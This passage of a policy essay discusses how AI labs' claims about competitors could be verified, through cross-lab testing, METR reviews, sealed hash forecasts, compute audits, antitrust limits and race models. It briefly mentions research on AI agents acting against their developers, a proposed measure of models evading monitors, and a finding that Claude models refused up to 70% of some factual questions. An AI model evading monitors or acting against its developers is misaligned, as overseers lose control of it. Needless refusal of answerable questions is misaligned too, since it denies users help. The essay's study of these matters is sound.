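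| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Rivals would release similar models in 6 to 18 months | A restricted release; urging defenders to hurry | A range of months, but no calculation | OpenAI caught up sooner; for Chinese labs it depends on the definition | The restriction, probably not; the urgency, yes |
| Slowing down, 2026 | Rivals would overtake a lab that slowed alone | Continuing to train, with short pauses | Its own incidents and some pauses, but no estimate of how long it could afford to stop | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training at about the same time, with little visible loss | Unclear; each lab also gains from being first |

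Outsiders learned most about the Chinese lag and Mythos, where they could test a rival's product themselves. They learned least about what rivals would do if a lab paused, which is the claim behind both Anthropic's new safety policy and the argument over slowing down. The labs' silence on this claim counts against them more than it does in most of the other cases, because publishing a rough estimate of how long they could pause would not expose any customer or informant. Either the labs have made such estimates and kept them private, or they have been making this argument without working out how long they could pause.

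Labs that stress safety more do not necessarily make claims that hold up better. Anthropic's forecast about Mythos was the most testable of the six, but its safety policy contains one of the least testable claims. OpenAI acted on a half-true rumor in 2022, but its March 2025 statement that America's lead was narrowing fits the data.

Hidden evidence matters most in the distillation case, because a wrong attribution could lead the government to punish an innocent lab. Naming a company should therefore require strong evidence, and the published counts alone aren't enough. Much weaker evidence is enough to close fraudulent accounts.

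## How such claims could be checked without exposing secrets

A lab that can't publish its evidence about a rival can still show it to someone who will keep it secret, or commit now to what it will publish later. For example, Anthropic could let an auditor read the logs behind its distillation accusations without exposing its customers. Labs, courts and governments already use methods like these, though rarely to check a claim about a competitor.

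| Method | What the lab hands over | Who receives it | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral testing | Nothing beyond its released model | Anyone who runs the tests | Test scores | Misses unreleased models |
| Testing by a rival | Access, perhaps with some safeguards off | The rival | Whatever the two labs publish | Needs the rival's cooperation |
| Confidential review | Internal documents, sometimes unreleased models | A reviewer bound to secrecy | The reviewer's verdict | The lab controls what the reviewer sees and may publish |
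| Sealed forecast | A short code now, the text later | Everyone | What the lab predicted, and when | The lab can seal several forecasts and open the best one |
| Court discovery | Whatever the judge orders | The other side's lawyers | The exhibits | Usually comes years late |
| Reporting laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Regulators and the public | How the lab handles its own risks | Says little about rivals |

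### Tests by outsiders and by rivals

Testing by a neutral party requires less trust than the other ways of checking these claims. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could estimate how far DeepSeek lagged without asking DeepSeek for anything. But when a lab justifies a decision by what rivals are about to release, neutral testers usually can't get access to the models in question.

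OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models, when unsure, refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

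Anthropic's praise for o3 is good evidence because it helped a competitor. But neither lab learned what the other was training next. The tested lab also controls access to its models. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said OpenAI could still run benchmarks and safety tests. Tests of this kind also provide less evidence about safeguards than about abilities, since Williams and colleagues found that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to judge how well even their own safeguards work.

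### What METR's reviewers found

The best public example of a confidential review concerns Anthropic's own model, not a rival's. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to support that conclusion, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

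METR got to see the survey questions and a summary of what happened afterward. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers describe several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of ability.
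- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but not the people whose answers implied low risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

The miscount changed one of 16 answers, but nobody outside Anthropic could have found it from the published report. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating research. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. A review of a claim about a competitor could easily end the same way, with the lab's conclusion correct but not supported by the evidence it gave.

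Anthropic could black out sensitive passages in METR's review or veto it. It did neither, but the power to veto is worrying because the public might see only favorable reviews. Anthropic partly solved this by letting METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

Redaction became a bigger problem in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, and METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and whether they mattered. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR found hard to interpret. Anthropic's August Risk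 Report received even less scrutiny. As thezvi notes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review and did not.

### One reviewer, four rivals

A reviewer inside one lab can't establish what another lab is doing. METR has run a project that avoids this problem, though for a different purpose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

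METR was studying whether AI agents might act against their developers, but a reviewer with the access METR had could check a claim that a rival has nearly caught up. The reviewer could run the same tests on both labs' unreleased models and publish only "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Suppose a rival's score could be any of 128 values. A lab that asks whether the score is in the upper half of the range, then in the upper half of what remains, and so on, will know it exactly after seven answers, because 2⁷ = 128. The reviewer would have to limit the number of questions, and preferably choose them before testing began.

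The rival would also have to agree to the tests, and it might prefer not to reveal its progress. A reviewer who will need access again may be reluctant to publish embarrassing findings. Checking claims about the near future would require testing models still in training, which the labs guard most closely.

### How to seal a forecast

Anthropic used cryptographic hashes to prove that it had found software flaws before it could safely describe them. A lab could do the same with a forecast about a rival:

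1. It writes down a precise forecast, such as "No other company will release a model that finishes The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 attempts before October 7, 2026."
2. It adds a long random string to the end.
3. It runs the whole text through a hash function such as SHA-256 and publishes the resulting code, which is 64 characters long.
4. After the deadline, it publishes the forecast and the random string.
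5. Anyone can run the same text through the function and see whether the code matches.

Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, so the lab can't revise its forecast afterward. The random string stops others from guessing the text. Without it, a rival who knew the usual wording could try ten company names with each of the next 36 months and find the match in at most 360 attempts.

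A dishonest lab could seal twelve forecasts, one for each month, and open only the one that came true. To prevent this, labs could number their sealed forecasts in a public register and promise to open them all. An auditor could also confirm that the sealed forecast was the one executives used to make their decision. Otherwise a lab might seal a cautious forecast for the public and act on an alarming one.

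The same method works for evidence. Anthropic could have sealed the records of the 16 million exchanges it attributed to Chinese labs in February. It would hash each record, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one code remained. It could later prove that a record had been in the collection by revealing only that record and about 24 intermediate codes, since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. A judge could then check a random sample without seeing the other conversations. This would show that Anthropic had not changed the records since sealing them, but not that it had named the right lab.

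### What a court can order

A judge can compel a lab to produce documents it would never volunteer. Much of the record on OpenAI's early fears about Google became public this way, but that took years and depended on two founders falling out.

A newer lawsuit might produce evidence sooner. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint in which four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. They based it on the companies' public statements. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about what each company knew of the others' plans. The companies would probably ask the judge to seal the most sensitive ones, and the public might see very little.

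### Whether any law covers competitor claims

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act mostly concern the risks of a lab's own models. None of them requires a lab to prove what it says about a rival, but each could indirectly cover some of those claims.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or about whether they are following their framework. Honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

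These rules don't cover a forecast that a rival will catch up in six months. But if OpenAI lowered a safeguard and falsely said it had "rigorously confirmed" that another developer's model was dangerous and less protected, that could be a false statement about compliance, because its framework requires that confirmation. The rules might also cover a lab's claim that its own model's risk was low because a rival's model was just as dangerous. Both readings seem plausible, but courts haven't tested them yet.

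New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It similarly requires developers to publish a framework, and it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. These requirements also concern the developer's own conduct.

The European Commission has the most useful power for checking such claims. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a lab defended weak safeguards by citing a competitor's progress, the Commission could question both companies and keep their answers confidential. But it can use this power only to assess whether a company is complying with the EU AI Act, so it couldn't investigate every claim about who is ahead.

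The laws also depend on estimates of computing power. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks California's threshold misses some capable models and says it left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵.

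McCandlish added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers. He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see its peers' training data. This claim about competitors supports a policy and flatters Anthropic, although it accompanies a request for rules that would bind the company. Rivals could settle the claim by disclosing how much computing power they used.

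### What Kaplan proposes to measure

Some labs have begun to publish figures that make their progress easier to compare. OpenAI released its pretraining loss in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the release "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

The disclosure, which covered 13 models that OpenAI had tested on code from its own internal software, was informative but hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' loss (the logarithm of their perplexity) had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. But measures of what OpenAI's models can do did not speed up by nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares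 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A rival could therefore cite the first trend to make OpenAI's progress seem alarming, or the second to make it seem less so.

Kaplan supports sharing this data but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for the common limits Pachocki proposed. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which raised scores on Anthropic's index from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 133 for 3.6 and 140 for 3.7, although the three models had almost the same loss. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Labs might respond by starting with smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe.

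He would measure three other things, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, summarizes:

- the model's overall ability after all its training, for example on a capabilities index
- whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Independent auditors working inside the labs would verify the results for models that outsiders can't use.

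The first measure would help check claims about who is ahead, and the third might show who is likely to be ahead next year. But the labs would have to run the same tests. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate loss on different data in different units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that even the way a model splits text into pieces affects the result. Anthropic's capability index has a similar problem. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

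Labs also have a reason to game any measure that has consequences. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be terrible at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weak if judged by its loss.

### What computing power can and can't show

Kaplan also disclosed that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude had typically been too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed 10²⁶ operations, a figure that includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Earlier estimates had also been too high. By March 2025, Anthropic had contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison,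 2025).

A competitor who judged Anthropic by its supposed computing power would therefore have overestimated what Anthropic spent on each model and underestimated how efficiently Anthropic trained it. Anthropic could be making the same mistake about its rivals.

Computing power is still useful for checking whether a rival is slowing down. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, along with its purpose and chip-hours. Auditors would check the log, and the public would see only the totals.

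In their example, research on new capabilities normally takes 66% of a company's computing power, and 20% during a slowdown. They think a basic version of the system would be too easy to cheat, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Audits that accurate can tell 66% from 20%, so they could show that a rival had kept a promise to slow down, but the rival might still make a breakthrough with the remaining 20%.

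### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may sometimes exchange information legally, but the risk of breaking the law is greatest when a few companies privately share current or future plans. An AI lab deciding whether to hurry needs that kind of information, such as when a rival will release its next model and how good the model will be.

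Older, aggregated data is safer to share. Until 2023, US guidance for health-care companies protected surveys if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic came from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. Frontier AI companies would struggle to meet the last two conditions because there are so few leading ones. Data that old would also be of little use when OpenAI and Anthropic can overtake each other in weeks.

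Publishing information is usually safer than sharing it privately, but it still carries risk. The consumers' lawsuit quotes Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

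The labs have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also suggests how to organize safety talks without an exemption.

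An antitrust exemption letting labs slow down together would greatly benefit the largest companies, since it could protect them from competition with each other. Checking claims about competitors requires much less. Each lab can sign a separate contract with a reviewer, who publishes a verdict and never passes one lab's data to another. METR's project with four rivals went ahead without an exemption. This arrangement would be riskier if the labs agreed among themselves how to act on the verdict, or used the reviewer to pass messages.

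Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for reviews of this kind.

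### Racing to the Precipice

Better information about rivals could also make the race more dangerous, as Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued using a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

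A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The amount of safety the winner chooses depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (*ne*) |
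| Only its own capability | *c* / (*ne* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / *e*, where Δ is the winner's lead over the second team |

The last formula is the easiest to derive. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore holds back only if

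*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which means that *s* can't be more than Δ/*e*. A leader with a small lead has to cut safety almost to nothing to stay in front.

The formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability μ | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
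| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In these examples, most of the increase comes from teams learning about their own. Real labs already know roughly how good their own models are, so the last two columns are the ones that matter for deciding whether to disclose. The danger differs much less between those two columns, and in the last row, disclosure makes the race safer.

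The averages also don't show how much the risk depends on the size of the gap the teams discover between them. With *e* = 1, two teams that learn they are only 0.1 apart face a 90% chance of disaster. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

### Which assumptions matter

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more hopeful result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They found that a race can be less dangerous when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own. A side that is clearly ahead has less reason to rush, and one that is far behind has less to gain from cutting corners. But making capabilities public can still increase the danger when the two sides turn out to be close.

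The older model's harsh result for close races depends partly on its rule that the highest score always wins. If luck also played a part, cutting safety slightly would no longer guarantee victory, so evenly matched teams would have less reason to give up nearly all their safety.

The teams in that model also choose only once and can't make agreements. Real labs can change course after seeing what others do. If two labs would both rather slow down together than race, proof that one has slowed could persuade the other to follow. Teams in the model can also learn about each other's capabilities but not their safety choices. If they could see and enforce those choices, two evenly matched teams could agree to be careful without either falling behind.

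The newer evidence is mixed. In the 2026 experiment, falling behind made players less safe, which is a reason to worry about telling a lab that it is losing. But every player knew who was ahead, so the experiment can't show whether ignorance would have been safer. A lab that doesn't know who is ahead may also imagine that it is losing, as OpenAI's founders often did. In the model of two labs with private warning systems, suspicion can keep the labs from acting on a real warning, which is a reason to share evidence of danger.

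Labs therefore have a stronger case for publishing their safeguards and warning signs than for publishing exactly how capable their unreleased models are. A reviewer could still compare those models in private. But announcing only large leads wouldn't avoid the danger of a close race, because the labs would soon work out that silence meant they were close. The reviewer would have to publish every result on a fixed schedule or publish none.

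A large lead would be worth announcing, at least for safety, because clear evidence of one could require Anthropic to delay under its own policy. Only someone with access to the other labs' unreleased models could supply that evidence, and Anthropic would have to be willing to ask for it.
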